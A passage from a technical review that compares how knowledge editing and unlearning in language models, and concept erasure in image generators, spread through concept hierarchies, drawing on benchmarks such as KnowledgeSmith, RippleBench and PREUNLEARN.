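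| Conflict | The model gives both 1953 and 1955 | 30% | 12% |
| Knowledge drift | The model makes new mistakes about cell structure | 18% | 10% |
| Worse at following instructions | The model can't explain DNA replication in several steps | 22% | 18% |
| More hallucination | The model invents a molecule | 5% | 4% |

The percentages for editing add up to more than 100%, so one response could count as several failures. The example of over-spreading concerns a neighbouring fact, not one beneath the edited fact, so the table provides little evidence about whether edits spread down a hierarchy.

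#### How KnowledgeSmith measures spread

The paper's appendix defines two measures of spread. The collateral change ratio (CCR) is for over-spreading, and residual retention (RR) is for under-spreading. For a set $Q$ of questions related to the edited fact,

$$\text{CCR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} d\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x),\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad \text{RR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_{\theta'}(x) = y_{\theta}(x)\big].$$

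Here $p_\theta$ and $p_{\theta'}$ are the model's predictions before and after the change, and $d$ measures the difference between them. RR is the share of answers that stay the same. If $d$ is 1 for a changed answer and 0 otherwise, CCR is the share that change, so the two add up to 100%. Neither measure separates related answers that should change from those that should not.

In practice, Luo and colleagues replaced both measures with accuracy on multi-hop questions. They counted the share of wrong answers as over-spreading for editing, and the share of right answers as under-spreading for unlearning. If an edited model and an unlearned model gave identical answers and got 75% of these questions right, the edited model would have 25% over-spreading and the unlearned model would have 75% under-spreading. The scoring alone can therefore create an apparent difference between the two models.

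The measure for editing has another problem. Elsewhere, the paper describes multi-hop questions as tests of whether a change has spread correctly. If the right answers are the updated ones, a wrong answer after an edit suggests that the change did not spread far enough, rather than too far. The table of failures is better evidence for the claimed asymmetry because it avoids these problems by classifying what the models wrote.

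Luo and colleagues also contradict themselves about where over-spreading is worst. They write in the introduction that it happens especially "at higher nodes", but in the results that it happens especially "in lower hierarchy levels".

#### Do root edits have a lower ceiling?

Luo and colleagues report that accuracy can be almost perfect for leaf edits but has a lower ceiling for root edits. However, their chart of the three levels covers a range of only about 20% to 23.5%, below the 25% that guessing would score on the four-option questions.

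Some of the edited models had also stopped working properly. After 1,000 training examples, Gemma (2B) scored 45.8% in biology, 45.8% in history, 54.2% in economics and 58.3% in physics for root edits, and the same for leaf edits. On a test of general knowledge it scored about 23%, slightly below chance. A model that chose the same letter for every question would produce this pattern, so Gemma's high scores on the edited subjects are not evidence that it learned the new facts, and comparing its root and leaf edits is meaningless.

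Llama 3.3 (70B) kept its general ability, scoring about 81% on the same test throughout. After 1,000 examples, its accuracy averaged 38.5% for root edits, 40.6% for intermediate edits and 33.3% for leaf edits. Each average seems to come from about 96 questions, so these differences may be noise, but they don't suggest that root edits have a lower maximum accuracy.

A follow-up experiment with MEND supports the claim better. Averaged over the four subjects, accuracy was as follows.

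| Level | 1 example | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 29% | 30% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 27% | 30% | 17% |
| Leaf | 34% | 36% | 35% |

Leaf edits did best, and their accuracy held up as the amount of training increased, while accuracy at the intermediate and root levels fell sharply. Intermediate edits did slightly worse than root edits in most cases, so accuracy did not decline steadily toward the root. These scores measure only how well an update worked at its own level, not whether a change at the root reached the leaves.

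#### What counted as unlearning

In KnowledgeSmith's unlearning experiment, Luo and colleagues put the updated fact in the retain set, so ReLearn trained the model to replace 1953 with 1955, as AlphaEdit did. They argue that this is closer to real situations, where knowledge is usually updated rather than erased. In belief revision terms, however, both methods perform a revision, so the experiment compares two ways of editing and does not test removal. *Editing as Unlearning*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, instead uses editing to unlearn, by changing the unwanted fact into a refusal or an "empty set" response. This is closer to removal because the model gets no new fact to state.

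Luo and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with gradient ascent, which does not supply a new fact. After 10,000 examples, average accuracy was 15.6% at both the root and the leaf level, and 19.8% in between. They interpret the results as confirming that root deletions have stronger effects further down, but the scores don't measure how deletions at one level affect another.

Their findings on stability also conflict. In the main experiments, they describe unlearning as the more cautious method. But when they changed five facts in a row, accuracy on the first fact fell only from 55.0% to 53.5% with editing, compared with a fall from 54.2% to 27.2% with unlearning, and they conclude that unlearning is inherently more disruptive. For the four Mistral and Gemma models, the published accuracy scores for editing and unlearning are nearly identical to two decimal places. Two different methods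 would be very unlikely to produce such similar scores, so this looks like an error, and the results for those models can't be used to compare the methods.

#### Should a root change always spread?

Luo and colleagues assume that changing a root concept should change everything beneath it, while changing a leaf should have only local effects. The assumption about root concepts is wrong for many of their own examples. If the double helix had been discovered in 1955 instead of 1953, it would still have the same shape and the same importance for medicine. A benchmark that rewards every change further down would also penalize a model for preserving an exception to a default rule.

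### Would exceptions survive?

No published benchmark appears to test whether exceptions survive an edit to the general rule. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *UniEdit* to cover more subjects and more kinds of ripple effect than earlier benchmarks, but they do not list exceptions to default rules among their aims. Kirkpatrick and Sterken, and also Sadhu and colleagues, tested exceptions in prompts and conversations without editing the model. Park and Choi trained models to accept a new exception to an existing rule, which is a different task from changing the rule while keeping an old exception.

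Testing whether an exception survives an edit to the general rule requires a property with at least three possible values. Dogs bark, for example, but basenjis are known for yodelling. If a developer edits the rule to "dogs meow", Labradors should meow and basenjis should still yodel. "Birds do not fly" would be a poor choice of edit because penguins already don't fly, so the answer about them is the same whether the exception has survived or the new rule has overwritten it.

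The exception also has to state what is true of basenjis, not only what is false. If a model's only exception were that basenjis don't bark, the new rule would still apply to them, and "basenjis meow" would be the correct answer.

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* treats specificity and inheritance as two criteria for successful default reasoning. In its example, a yellow penguin should inherit properties from penguins, not from birds in general. This suggests that a test of exceptions also needs questions about the exception's subconcepts.

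| Question after the edit to "dogs meow" | Correct answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| What sound do dogs make? | Meow | The edit failed |
| What sound does a Labrador make? | Meow | Under-spreading, or a stored copy of the old rule |
| What sound does an invented breed of dog make? | Meow | The model did not apply the new rule |
| What sound does a basenji make? | Yodel | Over-spreading if the answer is "meow" |
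| What sound does a brown basenji make? | Yodel | The exception did not pass down |
| Does a basenji have fur? | Yes | The edit damaged another inherited property |
| What sound does a wolf make? | Howl | The edit spread by resemblance |

The tester would have to ask the same questions before the edit, since a model that never learned that basenjis yodel can't preserve that exception. Invented categories would give the tester more control, because the model could first be trained on both the rule and its exception, and then only the rule edited. Sadhu and colleagues sometimes introduce an exception by denying the property directly and sometimes by calling the object "an exception to the rule". Training with both forms would show whether the wording affects whether the exception survives the edit.

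A fuller test would include exceptions to exceptions. In one of Kirkpatrick and Sterken's patterns, animals do not fly, birds do, and ostriches do not. Editing the rule for animals should not affect birds or ostriches, while editing the rule for birds should affect sparrows but not ostriches. The tester could also remove an exception and check that the subconcept follows the general rule again.

Measuring only the share of exceptions that survive would be misleading. An editing method that changed only the sentence about dogs would preserve every exception, because it would not affect any breed. The main score should therefore count an edit as correct only if the model's answer changes to meowing for Labradors and remains yodeling for basenjis.

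## How far does unlearning spread to related concepts?

After an edit, a tester can look for the new answer in related facts. Unlearning supplies no new answer, so a tester can only measure what the model has lost and judge whether it should have lost it. The two usual scores, forget accuracy and retain accuracy, cover only the knowledge targeted for removal and knowledge far from it. If a developer removes dangerous knowledge about viruses, forget accuracy shows whether the model still answers questions about dangerous viruses. Retain accuracy usually comes from a broad exam such as MMLU, which covers subjects like law, history and algebra. Neither test includes much about allergies or ordinary flu, where accidental damage seems most likely.

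*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports WMDP-Bio and MMLU scores for eight unlearning methods applied to Llama3-8B-Instruct. WMDP-Bio, the unlearning target, is a set of multiple-choice questions related to bioweapons. The original model answered 70% of these correctly, and the unlearned models answered between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU scores fell from 64% to between 52% and 63%. Two of the methods, ELM and RMU, had the same MMLU score and differed by two points on WMDP-Bio, so these scores give little reason to expect them to damage different things.

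*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) looks for lost knowledge that standard benchmarks miss. Some of these "knowledge holes" are close to the forget set. Others can be anywhere and vary between models, so the researchers train a second model to find them by writing test prompts. A judge model gives a prompt 10 points if it is valid and the unlearned model responds with gibberish, a separate quality-based score if the response is readable, and nothing if the prompt is invalid. This search is good at finding bad cases but can't show how common they are. Measuring that requires a systematic sample of topics at different distances from the target.

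### How RippleBench measures spread

*RippleBench*, a benchmark from December 2025 that its developers have since revised, provides such a sample. The first draft had 49,247 distinct questions, and the current version has 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics. An automatic pipeline produces them in four steps:

1. A language model names the topic of each of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio. After removing repeats, this gives 584 seed topics, such as anthrax.
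2. A search system called WikiRAG retrieves the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each seed. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.
3. A language model extracts facts from each article.
4. A language model turns the facts into five questions per topic, each with four options.

The semantic distance between a seed and another topic is the topic's rank in the seed's list, so the closest article is at distance 1. The current version also plots its results by the similarity of the embeddings themselves. The knowledge-delta of a topic $t$ is the accuracy it loses through unlearning,

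$$\Delta(t) = A_{\text{original}}(t) - A_{\text{unlearned}}(t),$$

where $A$ is the share of questions about $t$ that a model answers correctly. The ripple curve shows the average loss at each distance $d$:

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{|P_d|}\sum_{(s,t)\,\in\,P_d} \Delta(t).$$

Here $P_d$ contains every pair of a seed $s$ and a topic $t$ that are $d$ ranks apart. If unlearning affected only its target, the curve would drop to zero immediately. The neighbours of influenza B virus illustrate the distances.

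| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Influenza, Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, neuraminidase, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Enterovirus, rhinovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing, *Journal of Virology* |
| 500 and above | Berkeley DB (a database program), lists of films |

Ranks are not comparable between seeds. An article ranked 400th for influenza may still be closely related to it, but Wikipedia has much less about the Hadza people of Tanzania, so the article ranked 50th for them may already be off the subject. In the draft's example, the similarity scores of anthrax's neighbours ranged only from about 0.78 for the closest to 0.68 for the most distant.

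The developers checked the pipeline with 61 online workers, who gave more than 5,200 responses. Many of the biology topics were too specialized for the workers, so they saw only the easier questions and a parallel set about school subjects. When one topic was among the ten closest to a seed and the other was far away, 85% to 97% of answers agreed with the ranking about which was closer. When both were far away, agreement was about chance level. The distances are therefore meaningful only in broad bands.

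Workers answered 71% to 76% of the questions correctly when they could see the extracted facts, and 46% to 48% when they could not, so the questions evidently test those facts. But workers missed about a quarter of the questions even with the facts in view. Some questions may be poorly written, or the workers may have been careless.

### Large losses on the tested questions, smaller ones nearby

All eight methods lowered accuracy most on the topics closest to the seeds. The loss shrank with distance, but some remained beyond rank 50. GradDiff and TAR lowered accuracy the most, to more than 25% below the original model's on topics near the target.

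The second finding is that accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions was close to chance for every method, but much higher on questions about their immediate neighbours. The draft reported the same gap for newly written questions about the seed topics themselves. The developers conclude that the methods suppress particular examples without removing the concepts behind them.

These findings are compatible because the loss shrinks most sharply between the tested questions and the closest topics, where the curve begins. GradDiff lowers a model's score on WMDP-Bio, the tested questions, by 45 points. Suppose it also lowered scores by 15 points on the closest topics and 5 on the most distant ones. The loss on the closest topics would then be three times the loss on the most distant ones, but only a third of the loss on the tested questions.

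The loss on distant topics is over-spreading, since removing a model's knowledge of bioweapons should not make it give wrong answers about Berkeley DB. The size of this loss is uncertain, however, because RippleBench counts a question at every distance where its topic appears, which is nearly eight distances on average. An article might be third on the list for one toxin and 700th on the list for another. Unlearning removed knowledge of both toxins together, so the same loss counts at both distances, and some of the apparent damage at rank 700 may really be damage at rank 3. RippleBench's developers chose this method for its simplicity and mention the alternative of keeping only the shortest distance, which would probably make the curve steeper. MMLU scores don't depend on these ranks and also fell, by 1 to 12 points, so at least part of the distant loss is real.

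The gap between the tested questions and their neighbours looks like under-spreading, which is also what Luo and colleagues concluded about unlearning in KnowledgeSmith. But several other things could produce it:

- Some neighbours are misleading. Agent Orange is a herbicide that the American military used and also a punk rock band, so its list mixes articles about both.
- The new questions come from Wikipedia articles, which contain plenty of harmless facts. A model that has forgotten how a pathogen could become a weapon can rightly still know which animals carry it. In that case the higher accuracy is the correct result.
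- The correct answer is B or C in 82% of the new questions, and C alone accounts for 44%. A model that had lost everything but tended to choose C would score well above 25%.
- Grouping the neighbours by rank exaggerates the gap. It is substantially smaller when the developers group them by the similarity of their embeddings, probably because the first article on a list is not always very close to the seed.

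The developers argue that the workers' answers rule out a fault in the benchmark, because question quality did not change with distance. But that check compared the new questions only with one another, not with those in WMDP-Bio, so it can't rule out the second or third explanation. Rewording the WMDP-Bio questions without changing the facts would be a better test. If accuracy rose again, that would show the model had kept the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

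### Comparing the methods

GradDiff (gradient difference) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. TAR (tamper attack resistance) trains a model against simulated attempts to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning. The first three columns of scores come from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, which released the models that RippleBench tested. MT-Bench grades longer written answers.

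| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Ripple curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 64% | 7.8 | – |
| ELM | 24% | 59% | 7.6 | Recovers smoothly with distance |
| RMU | 26% | 59% | 6.8 | Recovers with distance, but the loss grows throughout training |
| TAR | 28% | 54% | 1.2 | Large loss at all distances |
| GradDiff | 25% | 52% | 1.3 | Large loss at all distances |

The curves for TAR and GradDiff need a different interpretation from the other two because both models often had trouble producing fluent text at all. Much of their loss on distant topics therefore probably has nothing to do with biology. Subtracting the loss on the most distant topics from the loss on the closest ones would give a rough estimate of how much depends on the topic. By that measure, the effects of TAR and GradDiff might not spread further than those of ELM. The two methods may have damaged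 performance on all topics, and on some a little more than others.

The difference between ELM and RMU is more informative because they score so similarly on the two standard tests. The developers tested each method at eight points during unlearning. RMU's accuracy fell steadily, while ELM's dropped early and then partly recovered, which suggests that stopping an unlearning run as soon as the forget score looks good could leave avoidable damage. GradDiff also recovered somewhat after a sharp fall. Two of the remaining methods, RR (representation rerouting) and PB&J, kept accuracy on distant topics close to the original model's even at the last point.

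None of the eight methods produced strong forgetting without lowering accuracy elsewhere. The methods that lowered accuracy most near the target also tended to lower it most at ranks 50 and 500.

To see whether the ripple curves depend on the model, the developers repeated the test with ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and with RMU on Zephyr-7B. The curves were nearly identical to Llama's, which suggests that their shape depends on the method rather than the model. The evidence is good for ELM but weaker for RMU, which was repeated on only one other model. Every test also used the same target and questions, so these may partly explain the similar shape. The developers attribute the small rises and dips shared by all the methods to the questions.

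### Distance does not show what should be lost

Semantic distance measures how closely two articles resemble each other, not where their concepts are in a hierarchy. The ten closest neighbours of influenza B include the broader concept (influenza), a sibling (influenza A) and a subtype of that sibling (H3N2). Neuraminidase, an enzyme on the surface of flu viruses, is slightly further away. It is neither above nor below influenza B in the hierarchy and is close only because articles about flu often mention it.

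How much a model should lose differs between related concepts. If a developer removes all of a model's knowledge of influenza B, its knowledge of influenza A and H3N2 should remain. So should the knowledge that influenza is a respiratory disease, since influenza A is enough to support that. But the model should lose any beliefs about the subtypes of influenza B that rested only on their being kinds of influenza B. A ten-point drop among the closest neighbours would produce the same curve whether the model had correctly lost those beliefs or wrongly lost its knowledge of influenza A.

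The test mixes membership with resemblance, as Rodriguez and colleagues found that models do internally. Labeling each neighbour as a general concept, sibling, subconcept or companion would allow a separate curve for each type. Wikidata already records many of these links for the topics of Wikipedia articles, so the labels could be added without writing new questions.

Measures of resemblance can also miss ripple effects that a developer would welcome. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* reports that models can unlearn harmful knowledge that was not in the unlearning data. As the title suggests, this knowledge may have little in common with the knowledge targeted for unlearning, except that both are harmful. A benchmark based on embedding distance would place the two far apart and count the loss of the untargeted knowledge as collateral damage.

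### Can developers predict the damage?

RippleBench measures damage after the model has changed. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict it beforehand by comparing the forget set with the texts that unlearning might damage. They also used many forget sets, while RippleBench had only one target.

They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten clusters by embedding similarity and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. They then unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen2.5 (7B), using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

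Su and colleagues sort the damage into three layers: the forget set, other passages from the same cluster, and passages from other clusters. Their main measure is perplexity, which doubles when the model gives the average token half the probability it did before. For gradient ascent on Llama, they also wrote a multiple-choice quiz about the passages.

| Layer | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Quiz accuracy before | Quiz accuracy after |
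|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same cluster | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other clusters | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Average perplexity rose most for the forget set and least for the other clusters in all six combinations of model and method. This agrees with RippleBench, although the two studies share no unlearning method and use different measures. Gradient ascent raised the forget set's perplexity almost 13-fold in Qwen, while NPO and UNDIAL raised it by only 5% to 65%, so the models may have forgotten very little in some of these runs.

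The damage looks much smaller on the quiz than in perplexity. Llama gave the forgotten passages about a fifth of their former probability per token, but it still answered 52% of the questions about them correctly, down from 61%. It seems to have lost the wording of the passages more than their content. The difference between the outer layers also nearly disappears on the quiz, where accuracy fell by about four points in the same cluster and three in the others. This suggests that unlearning harmed a model's knowledge of related topics only slightly more than its knowledge of unrelated ones.

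#### What the predictor achieves

Suppose that unlearning multiplies the perplexity of the forget set by $r_f$ and that of some other set by $r_e$. Su and colleagues try to predict the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\log r_e}{\log r_f}.$$

A value of 0 means that the other set was unharmed, and 1 means that it was harmed as much as the forget set. The averages in the table correspond to about 0.78 for the same cluster and 0.52 for the others. The predictor estimates $\rho$ from 80 features of the two sets, such as their length, their variety and the distance between their average embeddings. It does not require a model that has unlearned the forget set.

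Su and colleagues used nine clusters to train and test three kinds of predictor, always testing on clusters left out of training. They then tested the predictors on a tenth cluster. They highlight the best result in each test, but a developer would have to choose a predictor before seeing the results on the tenth cluster. The table therefore shows the predictor that did best in the first test and how it did on the tenth cluster. The scores are $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\rho$ that the predictor explains, where 1 is perfect.

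| Model and method | First test | New cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Prediction worked well for UNDIAL and moderately for the other two methods. These scores come from only one new cluster, so they could easily be different for another topic.

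Su and colleagues recommend using the predictor to rank forget sets by risk instead of to estimate exact damage. It is unclear how well it ranks them. They report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models, but another table gives 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama, apparently under the same test, and they don't explain the difference. Their claim that damage varies by a factor of 2.15 among forget sets under gradient ascent on Llama is also uncertain. They give the same figure for the difference between the first and third layers, and it matches the ratio of the averages they report for those layers. Their comparison of clusters still shows that unlearning some topics causes wider damage than unlearning others.

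The most useful feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. Unlearning did less damage when they were further apart. In the Llama test with the lower correlations, this kind of distance information alone predicted damage from UNDIAL as well as all 80 features (0.60 against 0.59), but it did worse for gradient ascent (0.43 against 0.54) and NPO (0.35 against 0.56). Long and repetitive forget sets also tended to do more harm.

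Like CLaRE, which Baser and colleagues proposed for edits, the predictor estimates how much will change but not whether the change is desirable. It counts every loss outside the forget set as damage, even on a passage in the same cluster that repeats a fact the developer wanted to remove.

How much work the predictor saves also depends on how often a developer unlearns. Training it took 90 unlearning runs for each combination of model and method, and Su and colleagues did not test whether a predictor trained on one model works on another. For a single request, unlearning the material and measuring the damage directly would take less work. A company that handles many requests on the same model could use the predictions to decide which forget sets to test first and which neighbouring topics to add to the retain set.

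## Does erasing a general concept from an image model erase its subconcepts?

RippleBench and PREUNLEARN measured similarity between topics rather than category links. Text-to-image models allow a more direct test of the hierarchy. A tester can erase the concept "vehicle", prompt the model for a bicycle and check whether one appears.

Most of these models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. At each step, layers called cross-attention connect the words of the prompt to regions of the picture. Most concept erasure methods change the weights in these layers so that the word for a concept no longer produces a picture of it. Some fine-tune the layers, while others calculate the new weights directly, much as ROME and MEMIT do for facts. Other methods keep the weights fixed and change the model's internal representation of the prompt.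 Some methods also choose what the model should draw instead. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) gives the example of R2D2, which a method might replace with the broader category "robot".

### Asking for a bicycle after erasing "vehicle"

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight image generator. Its hierarchy has 11 general concepts at the top, such as "vehicle" and "food", then 79 everyday objects, then variants of each object that add a size, color or material, such as "small red wooden car". This gives 5,056 prompts, and each model generated four images per prompt.

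After erasing "vehicle", the researchers prompted the image model for bicycles, cars, red cars and other vehicles. They then used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to identify which of the 11 general concepts best fitted each picture. The table shows how often this was still the erased concept. Three other models, which answered questions such as "Is there a vehicle in the image?", gave similar results.

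| Erased concept | Before erasure | After erasure, range over six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96% | 92–95% |
| Animal | 93% | 90–95% |
| Food | 94% | 88–94% |
| Furniture | 97% | 89–97% |
| Outdoor | 91% | 89–93% |
| Appliance | 91% | 88–91% |
| Sports | 88% | 81–85% |
| Electronic | 86% | 79–81% |
| Accessory | 92% | 75–82% |
| Kitchen | 95% | 59–66% |
| Indoor | 86% | 57–62% |

Saha and colleagues conclude that for 8 of the 11 concepts, the subconcepts still appeared 80% to 100% of the time with every method, although the rate for "electronic" was slightly below that range with three of the methods. For vehicles and animals, erasure made almost no difference.

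The two concepts with the largest drops, "kitchen" and "indoor", are more like settings for objects such as cups and teddy bears than general concepts that include them. For a cup, the yes-or-no question would ask whether the image contains a kitchen. A model with "kitchen" erased might draw the same cup against a plain background, which would lower the score even though the cup was still there.

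### Was the erased word only a label?

The methods worked much better when the prompt contained the erased word. In another test, Saha and colleagues erased a single object, such as "car", and prompted the model for it and its variants, such as "large blue car". The object's detection rate fell from 93% to between 23% and 34%. When they erased a general concept and prompted for its subconcepts by name, the average detection rate over the 11 concepts fell only from 92% to between 81% and 84%.

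This suggests that the word "vehicle" was little more than a label. The model can draw a bicycle from the word "bicycle" without first classifying it as a vehicle, so it can still draw bicycles after the label is removed.

Some evidence suggests that Stable Diffusion never connected general words firmly to their subconcepts. In *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023) generated 32 images for each of a set of general words from WordNet, a database that links English words by "is a kind of". They then used a classifier to estimate the probability that each image showed one of the word's subconcepts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.329, where a perfect model would score 1. The test includes obscure words, such as "phalanger", and ambiguous ones, such as "landing", and its classifier can recognize only 1,000 kinds of thing,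 so the score for a familiar word like "vehicle" may well be higher.

Erasing a concept can fail even when the prompt names it. All six methods stopped the model from drawing "a bird", but it still drew one when prompted for a red bird, and erasure generally became less reliable as the prompt differed more from the erased phrase. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) introduces a benchmark with a stricter test, in which the prompt describes an emerald as a deep green gemstone without naming it.

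If each subconcept can be prompted by its own name, a developer could erase them all individually. Saha and colleagues tried something similar with 63 variants of an object, such as "red couch". Erasing the variants one after another worked better than erasing them all at once, which left the models still drawing couches and teddy bears. But a red couch is an easier case than a real subconcept with its own name. The comparison also measured only how often the target appeared, so it doesn't show whether 63 erasures do extra damage elsewhere.

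### Damage to similar concepts

The same methods also removed much that should have stayed. When Saha and colleagues erased one object, the model's accuracy on the other objects and their variants fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. Accuracy fell more for concepts closer to the target. When four methods erased "cup", they reduced accuracy on cups to 8–10%, but they also reduced accuracy on wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Erasing "blue couch" stopped the models from drawing a blue chair.

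*EMMA* (2025), another benchmark, found the same pattern. Before erasure, Stable Diffusion drew concepts similar to the target and randomly chosen ones equally well. After erasure with any of four common methods, it did worse on the similar ones. For example, it had trouble drawing a motorbike after "bicycle" was erased. Erasure can therefore impair a concept that only resembles the target, even though models can still draw a bicycle, which is a kind of vehicle, after "vehicle" is erased.

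Erasure can also move an attribute to the wrong object. After "bench" was erased, a model prompted for a wooden bench and a bird drew a wooden bird. In prompts of this form, the attribute appeared on the other object 35% of the time before erasure and 52% to 61% afterwards. The word "wooden" is still in the prompt, and the model's attention for it shifts to the bird.

### Removing one subconcept and keeping its siblings

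A developer may instead want to erase one subconcept and keep everything around it. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (Chakrabarti and Baranwal, 2026) studies this in classifiers, mostly of images. The classifiers give only general labels, such as "insect". The goal is for the model to stop labeling cockroaches as insects while still giving mantises and dragonflies that label. This resembles adding an exception to the hierarchy more than deleting a concept, because the cockroach loses its link to "insect".

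Their method, ERASE, changes the input and leaves the weights as they were. For each subconcept, it calculates the average change to a picture that would make the model less confident in the correct general label. Let $\delta_{\text{forget}}$ be this direction for cockroaches and $\delta_{\text{retain}}$ the average direction for the other insects. ERASE then adds a multiple of

$$p = \epsilon_f\,\delta_{\text{forget}} - \epsilon_r\,\delta_{\text{retain}}$$

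to every picture that the model first classifies as an insect, and classifies it again. The first term disrupts the cockroaches, and the second protects their siblings. Without the second term, the model mistook a mantis for a feline.

The table gives average accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 subconcepts in 40 groups.

| Method | Forgotten subconcept | Siblings | Everything else, including siblings |
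|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| ERASE | 14.6% | 68.8% | 82.8% |
| Knowledge distillation | 14.3% | 70.9% | 71.1% |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the rest | 10.5% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| ERM-KTP | 15.5% | 55.5% | 51.0% |
| Boundary unlearning | 4.6% | 40.5% | 57.7% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 9.2% | 34.0% |

DELETE removed the target completely, along with nearly all of its siblings. ERASE did far better, but mostly outside the target's group. The siblings still lost almost 15 points, and distillation protected them slightly better with about the same amount of forgetting. ERASE's overall score is high largely because it never alters a picture that the model assigns to another group. On the CIFAR-100 images, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training forgot more and protected siblings better than ERASE on both models tested. On brain recordings of epileptic seizures,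 the model after ERASE still recognized 71% of the cases it was supposed to forget.

Chakrabarti and Baranwal acknowledge that the forgotten information may remain in the weights and that the method does not directly extend to generative models.

### Building the hierarchy into the method

Erasing many subconcepts can damage the general concept above them. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that Stable Diffusion gradually loses the ability to draw a person as a developer erases more celebrities from it. Their method is meant to remove macaws, jays and bald eagles while keeping "bird".

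It first groups similar concepts and has a language model name the general concept for each group. All the concepts in a group then share one small addition to the weights, so that a cross-attention layer turns its input $h$ into

$$Wh + ABh.$$

The method fixes $B$ in advance so that $Bh = 0$ for the main directions that represent "bird", and trains only $A$, so the addition has no effect in those directions whatever $A$ becomes. AlphaEdit protects its random sample of facts in a similar way, while this method protects the concept directly above the erased ones. A final step merges the additions for all the groups, so the protection is only approximate in the finished model.

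Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic terms together, then removed the parts of their method one at a time. The last score in the table measures how well pictures of the general concepts match their names.

| Version | Erased concepts still recognized | Kept concepts recognized | General concepts (CLIP score) | Size of additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.8% | 72.9% | 26.2 | 7.1 MB |
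| Without grouping | 6.0% | 72.5% | 26.0 | 28.5 MB |
| Also without protecting the general concept | 5.4% | 67.8% | 25.2 | 28.5 MB |

Grouping hardly affected what the model forgot or kept. Its main benefit was reducing the additions to a quarter of their size. Protecting the general concept did more than grouping to preserve other knowledge, but it did not improve erasure.

The experiment also doesn't show that erasure spreads down the hierarchy, because the method received the name of every concept it had to erase. The nine erased birds include the macaw and the ostrich, and the kept objects include siblings such as the hummingbird and the toucan. But the published score averages over all the kept objects, so it doesn't show the effect on siblings separately.

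#### Looking up the subconcepts

*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents HGSS, a method that looks up the words of each prompt in WordNet's hierarchy to find what to erase. If the target is "mammal" and the prompt mentions a poodle, HGSS identifies the poodle as a mammal and subtracts it from the model's representation of the prompt. A separate rule prevents HGSS from erasing a baseball bat just because the animal called a bat is a mammal.

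On the test by Saha and colleagues, the erased general concept appeared in 10% of HGSS's images, compared with 81% to 84% for the six methods that change the model's weights. The figure was 30% for the method that HGSS builds on, which selects words by similarity. Adding only the component that includes the WordNet lookup reduced this to 12%, so that component accounts for most of the improvement. HGSS did best on animals (2%) and worst on "indoor" (25%) and "kitchen" (19%). Dai and colleagues attribute the poor results to compound nouns, but WordNet also would not be expected to list a clock under "indoor", because a clock is not a kind of indoor.

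HGSS preserved related concepts only 30% of the time. Dai and colleagues caution against comparing this directly with the 53% to 67% for methods that change weights, because the sets of preserved concepts differ. Still, its low evasion may come partly from removing too much. The lookup component alone lowered preservation from 31% to 21%, and a second component, which keeps attributes attached to the right objects, recovered most of the loss.

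#### A space shaped like a tree

A model's internal space can also be built to suit a hierarchy. Hyperbolic space suits a large tree because its volume grows exponentially with distance, as the number of branches in a tree does. In ordinary (Euclidean) space, volume grows too slowly to fit such a tree without distortion. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2025) compares unlearning in CLIP, which uses ordinary space, and MERU, a similar model that uses hyperbolic space. Both models match pictures with texts rather than generate images. The unlearning method pushes pictures of dogs away from their captions, and the hyperbolic version also weakens the link that places a picture beneath its caption in the hierarchy.

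| Concepts removed and test | Ordinary: removed | Ordinary: kept | Hyperbolic: removed | Hyperbolic: kept |
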